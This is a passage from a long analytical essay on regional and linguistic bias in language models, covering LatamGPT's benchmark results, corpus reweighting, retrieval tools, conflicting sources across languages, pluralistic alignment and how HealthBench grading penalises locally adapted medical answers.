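LatamGPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026, does this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The project's model card, which StudioRose95 reposted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a corpus of about 297 billion tokens from 20 countries, gathered with more than 75 institutions. In the talk *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), who leads the project's pretraining team, names universities, national libraries and congresses as sources and notes that crawlers had not yet reached many of them. The card lists medicine and the hard sciences among the topics, but the data catalogue is due later,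 and until it is released outsiders can't tell how much of the corpus is research.

Florez estimates that the training run cost $360,000, compared with $1.2 million for training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. He calculates the computing needed as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, training from scratch takes 6.7 times as much computing, but he estimates that it costs only 3.3 times as much, so at least one of the two cost estimates is very rough. The project has had modest outside support. Inside Telecom's *LatAm GPT Brings AI Portuguese, Spanish to Latin America* reports $550,000 from a development bank, and TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports $250,000 in cloud credits that last until February 2027.

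The team released the model's weights in June 2026 without any test results. In *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026), a language model researcher ran his own comparison of the model with Llama 3.1. All the tests in the table are in Spanish except possibly CHOCLO, whose language he does not state. CHOCLO is a set of questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and public figures.

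| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | LatamGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 37.6 | 39.5 | +1.9 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 50.4 | 51.2 | +0.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 75.4 | 69.0 | −6.4 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 88.8 | 78.8 | −10.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 61.5 | 45.8 | −15.7 |

LatamGPT gained about two points on regional knowledge but lost nearly 16 on academic subjects. Training a model on new text can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Florez reports a similar problem during development, when accuracy on a related English-language test fell from 73% to 63%. His team tried making smaller adjustments at each training step and mixing science and mathematics text back into the training data. Araujo's results suggest that these measures did not fully solve the problem, though some of the loss may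 have come from the later fine-tuning.

Araujo argues that the regional corpus added knowledge that newer models had not been trained on. LatamGPT beat Google's Gemma 4 31B by 8.2 points on CHOCLO, but its base model, Llama 3.1, was already 6.3 points ahead of Gemma without adaptation, so about three quarters of the lead came from the base model. However, the project built CHOCLO from popular entities in Wikidata, a public database, so Llama's training data may already have included many of the answers. Questions about obscure local research might show a larger gain from the regional corpus.

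Gemma also scored 82.9 on the academic test, despite being less than half LatamGPT's size. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile warned that LatamGPT had no chance of competing with the large global models (Euronews, 2026), and Araujo's results support him on general ability.

Adaptation seems to work better when the original model barely knows the language. The Basque research centre HiTZ also adapted Llama 3.1 70B, and reports in *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* that its version beat the original by a large margin on Basque tests. The Basque corpus had about 4.2 billion tokens (HiTZ, *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*), about one seventieth as many as LatamGPT's. Llama already handled Spanish well, so LatamGPT had less to gain from more Spanish. But better scores in Basque don't show that the model relies on Basque research.

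The base model sets other limits too. In *Inherited Weights*, Camara (2026) argues that an adapted model keeps the base model's vocabulary, much of its knowledge and its licence. The vocabulary matters because a tokeniser built mostly for other languages breaks words into more pieces. Camara found that text in Indigenous South American languages needed 1.6 to 2.7 times as many tokens under widely used tokenisers. If a language needs twice as many tokens as English, a billion tokens of it hold about as much content as half a billion tokens of English. A corpus report that gives only token counts will therefore overstate how much a model could learn from such languages.

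### Changing the sampling weights

Developers can also change how often a model sees the text they already have. A common rule draws from each source in proportion to its size raised to a power:

share of source i = nᵢᵃ ÷ (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ)

Here n is the size of a source, k is the number of sources and a is a number between 0 and 1. When a is 1, each source keeps its natural share, and when a is 0, all sources get equal shares. Suppose prairie papers make up 85% of a collection, coastal papers 10% and highland papers 5%. With a = 0.5, the rule takes the square root of each percentage, giving about 9.22, 3.16 and 2.24. These add up to 14.62, so the highland share rises from 5% to 2.24 ÷ 14.62, or about 15%.

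| a | Prairie | Coast | Highlands | Highland share, compared with natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.0 times |
| 0.7 | 73% | 16% | 10% | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 3.1 times |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.7 times |

The method is easy to apply because it needs no new documents, but it can't add facts. If the three sources hold 85, 10 and 5 billion tokens and the model trains on 100 billion, then with a = 0.5 it trains on each highland paper about three times and skips a quarter of the prairie text. With a trillion training tokens, it repeats each highland paper about 31 times. By then it may be memorising sentences instead of learning anything more about maize, and any mistakes in those papers are repeated just as often.

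Repetition becomes extreme with very small sources. If BigScience had applied a = 0.5 to its corpus, treating African languages as one source and all other human languages as another, the African share would have risen from 0.03% to 1.7%, and the model would have trained on the same 0.4 gigabytes about 57 times as often. Badhe and colleagues note that models often need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts, so a few extra passes may not be enough either.

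Developers can reduce word-for-word memorisation by leaving some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model, so that it is never trained to reproduce a whole passage. The Apertus team left out 2% of tokens and tested the method on book extracts planted in the training data up to 128 times. The method largely prevented the model from reproducing the extracts, but it does not make a small collection more varied.

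More local text is the better solution where it exists, but even well-funded countries don't have enough of it. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a Norwegian project increased its corpus from 25 billion tokens to 88 billion by early 2025 with library collections, news, broadcast transcripts and Sámi text. The larger corpus is about 0.6% of the size of the one Apertus trained on. Florez suggests adding synthetic text written by a model. But if that model assumes by default that farms are on prairie, its text about highland farms may repeat the assumption.

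Apertus covers many languages without giving small ones extra weight. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the languages in their multilingual web data at their natural frequencies (a = 1). Their quality filter kept the best third of the text in 20 large languages. To preserve the proportions, they then used only a random third of the text in all the other languages, and a tenth in the last two stages of training. Keeping all the text in the smallest languages would have added few tokens. Multilingual web text fell from about 41% of the available tokens in the first stage to 33% in the last.

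Even a corpus that is perfectly balanced by language may underrepresent some countries. Suppose a corpus has 90 Spanish-language papers from Spain and ten from the Andes. Tripling the weight of Spanish is equivalent to having 270 and 30, so Andean papers still make up 10% of the Spanish text. A developer could apply the formula to countries, but most corpora don't label documents by country. Authors' addresses are an imperfect substitute because they don't show where a trial took place.

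Balancing the training data by country can also leave its viewpoints unbalanced. Papers from ten countries may all follow the same American guideline. If the highland papers come mostly from fertiliser companies, tripling their weight would triple the companies' influence.

### Looking sources up

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents to consult without changing its weights. In the French study of brain-scan guidelines, attaching the right document raised accuracy on non-American guidelines from about a third to 80–90%. Araujo favours retrieval for Latin America because one well-maintained collection of local documents could serve any model, including future ones. Updating a guideline would mean replacing a file.

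But someone has to find a document before attaching it. Ai2 Asta, a research assistant that the Allen Institute for AI launched in August 2025, finds documents itself. It rewrites a user's question as two searches of Semantic Scholar, one of about 108 million abstracts and one of passages from more than 12 million open-access papers. It ranks up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, keeps the 50 most relevant, picks out quotations and writes a report with citations.

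Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, gave it ten questions about the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact. They asked each question twice, on 29 October and 2 November 2025. The reports cited 262 references the first time and 273 the second, or about 26 and 27 each. (The paper gives the first average as 22.2, but its own counts add up to 26.2.)

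Three venues, *Scientometrics*, *PLoS ONE* and arXiv, supplied 29% of the references in the first round and 31% in the second. *Scientometrics* specialises in this field, so its share is unsurprising, but *PLoS ONE* and arXiv together supplied 13–15%. In Asta's public records, which cover about 4 million citations on all subjects, the three most-cited venues account for only about 7% of citations. Much of the concentration in the experiment therefore seems to come from the narrow choice of questions.

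Asta also cited famous papers less often than models working from memory did. About a fifth of the references in each round had more than 100 citations, and about a tenth had none. Search can evidently find papers that a model would be unlikely to recall. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa did not record the country or language of the cited papers, so their results don't show whether Asta favours research from particular places.

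A regional skew could arise at several points in how Asta works. It can't find a journal that Semantic Scholar lacks, and if Semantic Scholar has only a paper's abstract, Asta can't search the methods or results. In the experiment, it retrieved about 250 passages per question but never more than 19 abstracts. Semantic Scholar's ranking also favours highly cited papers and direct title matches, which could put a highland trial with a Spanish title far down the list. Asta can also cite papers mentioned in the passages it quotes, and those mentions follow authors' existing citation habits.

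When Asta found no relevant passage, it sometimes wrote a claim from the model's memory and labelled it as such. This happened mainly in the first round. A gap in the index can therefore bring back the default that retrieval was supposed to replace. If Semantic Scholar has no highland trials, for example, Asta might fill in the prairie figure from memory. The label is useful, but a hurried reader may miss it.

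The references also changed between rounds. For one question, only 13 of the first 38 references reappeared, while for another, 21 of 22 did. A single search is therefore weak evidence of whether a tool includes local research.

A smaller, dedicated collection avoids some of these problems. A health ministry could store its current guidelines, labeled by country and date, and have the software search them first. Someone would still have to scan old documents, remove those that have been replaced and decide which body's advice to include. Users would also have to state their country, or the software would have to ask.

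### When the documents disagree

Suppose the search finds both the highland leaflet and a prairie one. Each figure is correct for its region, and a good answer would explain this. Östling and Kurfalı's experiment suggests that many models would just pick one figure.

Researchers planted two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles, each in a different language. One might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and the other John Ashwren. They asked 12 models for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If a model named the singer from the Chinese sentence both times, the language had probably determined its answer.

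The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. GPT-5.2 gave both names in 0 of 2,400 tests with about 1,000 words of news, and in 13 of 2,400 with about 25,000 words. The instruction to give only a name discouraged a fuller answer. Without that instruction, the models reported more contradictions but still missed most of them.

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases. That seems to be a mistake. They divide by 1,200 comparisons for each pair of languages, but their design has 1,200 for all ten pairs together:

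4 types of sentence × 6 orderings of names × 5 question languages = 120 comparisons per pair

When GPT-5 mini chose between English and Russian, its answer followed the language in 97 of those 120 comparisons (81%), and English won 93 of the 97. Across all ten pairs, English won 221 times and Russian 38, so language determined at least 22% of this model's comparisons. The effect is therefore much larger than the paper suggests, at least for some models.

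Most models tended not to choose Russian sources, and in the longest collections they tended to choose Chinese ones. Many also tended to choose sources in the language of the question. If this carries over to research, a doctor who asks in English might get the English guideline even when the software has also found the French one. The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain the pattern well, since models often chose Turkish sources over English ones.

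The experiment used invented facts in news, mostly tested small models, and kept reasoning to a minimum. It did not include Spanish, Portuguese or any sub-Saharan African language. A model with more time to reason, or one reading real guidelines, might do better.

Repetition may be a bigger problem for under-represented regions. Östling and Kurfalı summarise earlier work in which models relied more on repeated claims, sometimes even when the sources were unreliable. If a search returns nine prairie trials and one highland trial, 150 kilograms appears nine times in the model's input. The software could limit how many documents it takes from one region, label each with its location, and instruct the model to report disagreements. In another study they describe, top models found about 60% of planted contradictions when instructed to look for them, so the instruction should help but won't catch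 every disagreement.

### Material that should stay out

Adding sources does not always improve a collection. A community may share knowledge of medicinal plants only with its own members, or restrict a ceremony to certain people. A researcher may have published an account of either decades ago without asking whether outsiders could reuse it. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that Indigenous peoples should control information about their communities and knowledge, even when someone else holds the copyright.

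The consent checks in AI training are narrow. The Apertus team took the instructions that websites gave crawlers in January 2025 and removed blocked pages from all its earlier web data too, which cut about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. This goes further than obeying only the instructions in force on the day of the crawl. But the team checked only the largest sites, up to a million English and a million non-English ones, and treated a site with no available instructions as open to use. A small community's website could therefore count as consenting because nobody there knew about crawlers. And if a university website hosts a recording of a healer, the university rather than the healer writes the instructions.

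Open licences have the same weakness, because an author can license an article about a community's plants without the community having any say. Before collecting such material, a developer would need to find out who may speak for the community, what uses it accepts and whether it can later withdraw its permission.

A text is difficult to withdraw once a model has learned from it, and practically impossible to withdraw once people have downloaded the weights. The Apertus method of preventing recitation might stop a model from reproducing an account of a ceremony word for word, but the model could still describe the ceremony. With retrieval, a community can keep the documents on its own server, delete them, and decide who may search them. It may also decide not to digitise them, so a low representation ratio for such material can reflect the community's wishes.

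### Testing before and after

A developer should run the same behavioural test before and after changing the training data, with the same prompts and settings. Corpus figures can't replace this test, because the model might still recommend 150 kilograms even after the share of highland papers in its training data has tripled.

For maize, the test needs questions that name the highlands, questions that name the prairie and questions that name no place. Suppose the model gives the right highland figure 20% of the time before the change and 80% afterwards, while its accuracy on the prairie stays at 95%. The change has then fixed the model's failure to produce the highland figure. If prairie accuracy drops to 60%, the developer has moved much of the error to prairie farmers. If answers improve only on questions that name the highlands, the model has learned the highland figure but still makes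 the same default assumption when a question names no place.

The developer also needs tests of unrelated abilities. Without the mathematics and academic tests, LatamGPT would look like a small but clear success. CHOCLO measures knowledge of the region, so the two-point gain doesn't show whether LatamGPT relies on Latin American sources when a question names no country. The same project built both the model and CHOCLO, so questions written by someone else would be a stronger check.

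A before-and-after comparison alone can't show that the local content caused an improvement, because LatamGPT also had more training in Spanish and Portuguese. A fairer test would train a second copy of Llama on the same amount of general Spanish and Portuguese text, then fine-tune both copies in the same way. If only the copy trained on regional text improved, the regional content would be the likely cause.

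For retrieval, the tester should run each question several times, because the sources can change between runs. It also helps to record whether the local document was in the index, the search returned it and the answer used it. If the highland leaflet isn't in the index, someone has to add it. If the search returns it but the model still answers 150, adding more leaflets probably won't help.

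## Choosing what the default should be

Suppose a developer has balanced the maize research so that highland trials make up 30% of the total, matching the highlands' share of the crop, and the model can recall both recommended rates. A farmer asks how much nitrogen maize needs without giving a location. Balancing the data doesn't determine whether the model should give one rate, give both or ask where the farm is. If the model averaged the trials, it would recommend 123 kilograms per hectare (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 150), about twice what highland maize needs and too little for the prairie.

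Developers have to choose the default on other grounds, such as what kind of question it is and what happens if the answer is wrong.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways a model could serve people who disagree.

In Overton pluralism, the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

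In steerable pluralism, the model answers from a specified perspective, such as a school of ethics or a national guideline. The answer should follow faithfully from that perspective.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would:

P(model gives answer y to question x) ≈ P(a member of the population gives y to x)

If 70% of a country's adults support a policy, the model should support it in about 70 of every 100 runs.

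The last kind is useful for simulating a survey but usually bad for advice. If 70% of doctors would prescribe a drug and 30% would not, a model that matched them would recommend it to about 70 of every 100 identical patients, chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues say this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

Steerable pluralism suits norms, because a user in Norway needs Norwegian prescribing rules whatever most of the world does. Overton pluralism suits framings, because an answer on child labour can describe both weak law enforcement and household poverty as causes without deciding which matters more. None of the three kinds of pluralism fits findings well. How much a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, so the model should give the best estimate and its uncertainty, and present rival answers only where the evidence is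 unsettled.

Several answers can also be correct without any disagreement. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden and Donald Trump are both correct answers, because the office changed hands on 20 January. The maize question similarly lacks a location, so presenting 60 and 150 kilograms as two "perspectives" would wrongly suggest that agronomists disagree.

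### Sorting the parts of a question

Most practical questions mix these types. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, Dhingra argues, a model should give the same verified facts about drug interactions every time and consistently avoid dangerous doses, but offer a range of treatments. It therefore makes sense to choose a default for each part of an answer:

1. Decide whether the part is an empirical claim, a recommendation that depends on place, or a value judgement.
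2. For an empirical claim, weigh the studies by their methods and their relevance to the user, and ignore the prestige of the country or university.
3. For a recommendation that depends on place, use the location if the user has given it. If not, ask when a wrong guess could do harm, and otherwise answer and state where the answer applies.
4. For a value judgement, set out the main alternatives and what each one gives up.

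Weighing relevance is the hardest of these, because a study's origin sometimes matters for good reasons. A trial's location affects its soil and climate, while the fame of the university that ran it does not. One rough way to combine method and relevance is

expected error = √(s² + m²)

where s is the statistical error of the result and m is how far the right answer for the user is likely to differ from the right answer where the study took place. Suppose the 900 prairie trials put the best rate at 150 kilograms with a statistical error of 2, but an agronomist expects highland soils to shift it by about 50. The expected error for a highland farmer is about 50. A single highland trial that found 60 kilograms with a statistical error of 20 has an expected error of 20, so it is the better guide despite being much less precise. Weighting each figure by one over its squared error gives a combined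 estimate of about 72 kilograms.

For a drug that works much the same everywhere, m is close to zero and the larger trials should get the most weight, wherever they took place. Estimating m still takes judgement, but the formula makes clear what people need to show when they claim that foreign evidence "doesn't apply here".

### Which fish are safe in pregnancy?

HealthBench, the medical test mentioned earlier, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI assembled. In one, a user asks, "Which fish are ok to eat when expecting?" without naming a country.

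Testing can show which kinds of fish contain a lot of mercury, but which low-mercury fish a user can buy depends on where they live. The right amount of caution is partly a value judgement, because fish is nutritious but some people would rather give it up than accept any mercury. The table compares several ways of answering a user in Mumbai and a user in Boston.

| Way of answering | User in Mumbai | User in Boston |
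|---|---|---|
| American list with no label | Gets fish she may not find | Gets a useful list |
| Indian list with no label | Gets a useful list | Gets fish she may not find |
| General rule only | Has to work out which local fish qualify | Has the same problem |
| Question about location first | Gets the right list one message later | Gets the right list one message later |
| General rule, labelled examples, offer to adapt | Can use it at once | Can use it at once |
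| Every country's official advice | Has to search a long answer | Has to search a long answer |
| One country's list, drawn at random by population | Depends on luck | Depends on luck |

The labelled answer seems best here, and it can be short: "Most fish are fine in pregnancy if you cook them thoroughly. Shark, swordfish and marlin are best avoided because they are high in mercury. Common low-mercury choices include rohu, katla and pomfret in India, and cod and catfish in the United States. If you tell me where you live, I can suggest others."

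This answer leaves out the value judgement, which is reasonable unless the user asks whether to eat fish at all. Asking first is better when a wrong guess would be dangerous, as with an antibiotic dose. In an emergency, the model should give the advice that applies everywhere before asking anything.

### Should medical answers match across languages?

The labelled answer is close to what defenders of a single best-evidenced answer want, because it gives everyone the same warning about mercury. Their case is strongest when errors affect speakers of one language. Bui and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression and produced more stigmatising answers when prompted in Chinese instead of English. Those differences can't be defended as cultural adaptation. According to another study they cite, online health information is often of lower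 quality in languages other than English, so a model that adapts to a language may pick up the errors of the worst web pages in that language.

Treating one language's answers as correct is poorly justified. Bui and colleagues found that most multilingual medical tests are translations that keep the original answers. Two extend a Spanish licensing exam to other languages without consulting doctors elsewhere, so a French or Italian answer counts as wrong if it differs from what Spanish doctors wrote. Developers usually reuse the original answers because they lack material, and few argue that the answers should be identical across languages.

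Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose whether medical answers should rest on current science regardless of language, or reflect the medical approaches prevailing in the culture of the language used. The science-based position was chosen by 19% of anthropologists, 54% of medical professionals and 61% of researchers in language processing. Among medical professionals, the share was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States.

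They conclude that neither position clearly wins. That's fair, but the choice of options probably contributed to the split. Both options concern language, and neither describes an answer that stays the same in every language but changes with the patient's country. Someone who wants a Turkish speaker in Berlin to get German screening advice would have to pick the first option, even though they think medical advice should vary by country. Only the first option mentions science, which may also have attracted people who dislike unscientific medicine more than they care about consistency.

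Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors favour adaptation because they are more aware of cultural differences. In support, they report that the share of medical papers indexed under culture was also highest in the United States and lowest in Germany. With only three countries, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

A more basic gap, as they point out, is that nobody has tested which approach leads patients to better decisions. A trial could randomly assign users in several countries to receive consistent or adapted answers, then check whether they chose a suitable treatment. Until someone runs one, the sensible default is to keep facts such as how a drug works the same in all languages, and to match guidelines, prices and availability to the user's stated location.

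### False balance and undeserved doubt

A model that tries to represent everyone can treat weak evidence as equal to strong evidence. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false balance, but their definition of a reasonable answer adds to it. If wide agreement is enough to make an answer reasonable, a herbal tea that many people believe cures malaria could be listed beside a drug that has succeeded in trials. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models were bad at this in 2024.

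It is safer to give popularity no weight as evidence for empirical claims, and to report it only as a fact about what people use.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes an example of a model stating evidence plainly. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. In the answer that OpenAI (2025) approves, the model says major medical bodies have found that the practice lacks scientific validity, and adds that the criticism doesn't condemn any religion. Because the user asked for a critical paragraph, the example doesn't settle what a model should volunteer when asked a neutral question.

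The opposite danger is dismissing good evidence because of who produced it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* that people can be wronged specifically as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts some people need to understand their experience or explain it to others. Fricker's usual example is sexual harassment before the term existed.

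In research, the first idea means that it is wrong to give a trial less weight because it is Kenyan. The second idea is about framing. If the literature on farming describes highland growers only as people who have failed to adopt modern methods, a model trained on it may have no ready way to describe why they plant as they do.

The argument has limits. Fricker was writing about prejudice between people, and a model that gives a lower score to a paper from an unfamiliar university may have the same effect without being prejudiced. The argument also doesn't imply that all evidence deserves equal credibility. A small trial with no control group deserves little wherever it took place, and giving it extra weight out of fairness could harm the patients or farmers the argument is meant to protect. The injustice lies in giving evidence less credibility than it deserves, so judging studies by their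 methods and relevance answers much of the complaint. Some of it remains, because methods that need expensive equipment are easier to use in rich countries.

### Stereotypes and long answers

A model that adapts to users can also assume too much about them. Bui and colleagues argue that language is a poor guide to location. Even when a model knows where someone is, that only roughly indicates what the person is like. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model with overly broad perspectives will flatten the differences within each group. A model that switches to herbal remedies whenever a user mentions India would fail the many Indians who want the drug with the best evidence.

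A developer can reduce this risk by having the assistant adapt only what the stated fact affects. Living in Mumbai affects which laws, prices and fish are relevant. It is much weaker evidence of someone's religion, diet or attitude to medicine, and the assistant can ask about those if the answer depends on them.

Pluralism can also make answers long and evasive. Overton pluralism in particular requires presenting several views, which a user asking what to buy for dinner doesn't want. The procedure helps by limiting alternatives to value judgements and unsettled evidence. Leaving out alternatives that wouldn't change what the user does also helps. If ten countries' guidelines all recommend the same scan, the model can just recommend the scan. If they differ, asking which country the user is in will usually take less of her time than having her read ten guidelines.

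### How graders can bring the old default back

A model can be marked down for following a good procedure. Dey, S and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond the Rubric* using Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot looks up answers in a local collection. The Myna Mahila Foundation, an Indian charity where two of the researchers work, developed it.

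They selected 637 HealthBench conversations on these subjects and tested the chatbot on the 330 that consisted of a single message. It answered 244. HealthBench gives each question its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and an automated grader awards the points for each one an answer meets. The scores were consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly.

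On the fish question, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury Indian fish such as rohu, katla and pomfret and advised cooking them thoroughly. It lost marks for not listing fish mainly sold in the United States. When asked whether breastfeeding in public is legal, it described Indian law, but the criteria required American law and a mention that laws differ between countries. When asked what it costs to fit a contraceptive coil, it gave prices in rupees and said that government hospitals do it free, but the criteria required American insurance rules and a price in dollars.

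These examples are convincing criticism of how HealthBench judges a local service. But the questions didn't mention a country, and Myna Bolo answered as though every user were in India. That's right for a chatbot whose users live in Mumbai, but a general chatbot that did so would be making the same mistake as one that assumes every user is American. It's reasonable to require a general chatbot to mention that laws differ, but not to require it to cite American law in particular.

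Some other examples have little to do with region. In one, the user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??", and the chatbot interpreted 48 as hours, but in the criteria it was the user's age. In another, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicines. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, while the criteria called for examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs require a prescription in India, but sertraline, one of the drugs listed, also requires one in the United States. An answer that named effective treatments and urged her to see a doctor soon would arguably have been better in either country.

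The paper shows that the problem exists in a test that many developers use. It doesn't report the average score or how many of the 244 answers lost marks for regional reasons, so it doesn't show how much the problem changes a model's overall result.

The effect could be larger if a developer used such criteria as a reward in post-training. Suppose an answer about fish earns 10 points for the American list and 5 for cooking advice. If two models both give the cooking advice, one that adds good Indian examples gets 5 points, and one that gives everyone the American list gets 15. Training would push the model back towards the American list, even if the developer had balanced the research beforehand and the model had learned the Indian list.

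Dey and colleagues propose keeping HealthBench and adding checks that are dated, account for the region and test for a property instead of a fixed list. A property check might test whether the answer "names low-mercury fish sold where the user lives, or gives a rule for choosing them". Both Myna Bolo's answer and an American one could pass, each for the right user. When a question gives no location, another check could deduct points from answers that give local information without saying where it applies.

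They also found that the model answers in HealthBench were often several hundred words long, but the women they work with prefer short answers with clear next steps. Rewarding length would worsen the problem of long, evasive answers.

### Who chooses the perspectives?

To decide which answers count as reasonable, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the replies, and keeping those with enough support. The result can depend on which population is surveyed. If everyone in a country of 50 million held a view that nobody held elsewhere, it would have about 0.6% support in a worldwide poll and 100% in a national one. A 5% threshold would exclude the view if the poll were worldwide and make it the only accepted answer if the poll were national. Panels of experts avoid this problem, but someone has to appoint them, and Sorensen and colleagues note that panels are hard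 to use at scale.

Researchers who study fairness in AI aren't a neutral panel either. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 onwards, and found that 48.7% had first authors in the United States. The share was 58.3% for general work on fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and tests used in medicine and other fields, and about 45% for work on health. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this concentration gives a few countries influence over which harms researchers recognise and which kinds of evidence they treat as valid, a concern close to Fricker's second kind of injustice.

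The papers came mostly from English-language sources and from indexes based in the Global North, so the study shares the skew it measures. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect better coverage to change the size of the imbalance but not its direction. They give no baseline, such as each country's share of all AI research, so the figures don't show whether fairness research is more concentrated than the rest of the field. The figures also don't show that American definitions of fairness work badly elsewhere. To test that, researchers would need to apply the same fairness test in several countries and check whether it catches the harms that people there report.

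AI companies make many of these choices in documents like the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists two defaults from an earlier version that bear on pluralism: assuming an objective point of view, and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The second resembles steerable pluralism because it lets a user ask for the case for one side. Users can change both defaults.

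On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values, one of which is care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants.

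For the fish question, this favours a local answer if the user has already mentioned living in Mumbai. If the context doesn't include a location, the "relevant" norms could be anyone's, and the model still needs a rule for when to ask. A remembered location can also be the wrong one to use, for instance if the user is asking on behalf of a sister in Toronto.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An underspecified medical question on which national guidelines conflict would better test the principle on norms than a case where every society agrees.

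A written rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In August 2025 OpenAI described a study comparing its rules for models, the Model Spec, with public opinion. Each participant ranked four possible answers to a prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. The comparison can show where the public disagrees with the Spec, but OpenAI cautions that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the reasoning model had been trained on human preference data. If those preferences came mostly from one country, the model might interpret an ambiguous rule as people there would, and the comparison would understate how much people elsewhere disagree with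 the Spec.

### Measuring pluralism

A model can do well on one kind of pluralism and badly on another. If it answers every political question with the same fair summary of both sides, it has Overton pluralism, but its answers don't vary as a population's would, and it may still argue a specified position badly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that each kind needs its own evidence. It adds that when a model changes its answer to fit a specified perspective, the new answer may still not represent that perspective faithfully. A model told to answer as a Peruvian doctor might add a few references to Lima without changing its American recommendation.

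Existing tests cover opinions better than they cover evidence or rules. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used tests of distributional pluralism, and both compare models with survey answers. These comparisons can be fragile, as the dispute over value surveys showed. A model that matched every country's opinions could also still give a user the dose recommended in the wrong country.

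In 2026, Bui and colleagues tested 11 openly available models on their own survey question. They told each model to answer as a medical professional, a language-processing researcher or an anthropologist in one of the three countries. The table shows how often people and models chose the same answer for every language, averaged over the countries.

| Who answered | Language-processing researchers | Medical professionals |
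|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 61% | 54% |
| Models prompted in English | 80% | 84% |
| Models prompted in Spanish | 74% | 79% |
| Models prompted in German | 67% | 69% |

The paper labels its main figures for the models, 80.0% and 83.6%, as averages across languages, but they match the results for English alone. Averaging the three languages gives about 74% and 77%. By these averages, the models still overstated support for consistency, but by roughly 12 and 24 percentage points instead of 19 and 30.

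The models' answers also didn't reflect the differences between countries. American doctors were the least likely of the three groups to favour consistency, yet naming the United States barely changed the models' answers, and prompting in English shifted them towards consistency. A developer who used these models to find out what doctors want would have been wrong about the United States in particular, the country one might expect the models to represent best.

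*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested steerable pluralism by checking whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models were about equally accurate in their final answers, even though the decision process of some followed the intended policy much more closely than that of others. The same could happen with medical guidelines wherever they agree, so a test of steerable pluralism needs cases where the guidelines conflict.

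Some researchers train models directly for pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several defensible views in a single answer. An earlier system combined the outputs of separate models for different communities, so using one small model could make the method cheap enough for local developers. But a test that only counts the views in an answer would reward a model for adding the malaria tea, so the score also needs to depend on whether the answer identifies which claims have good evidence.
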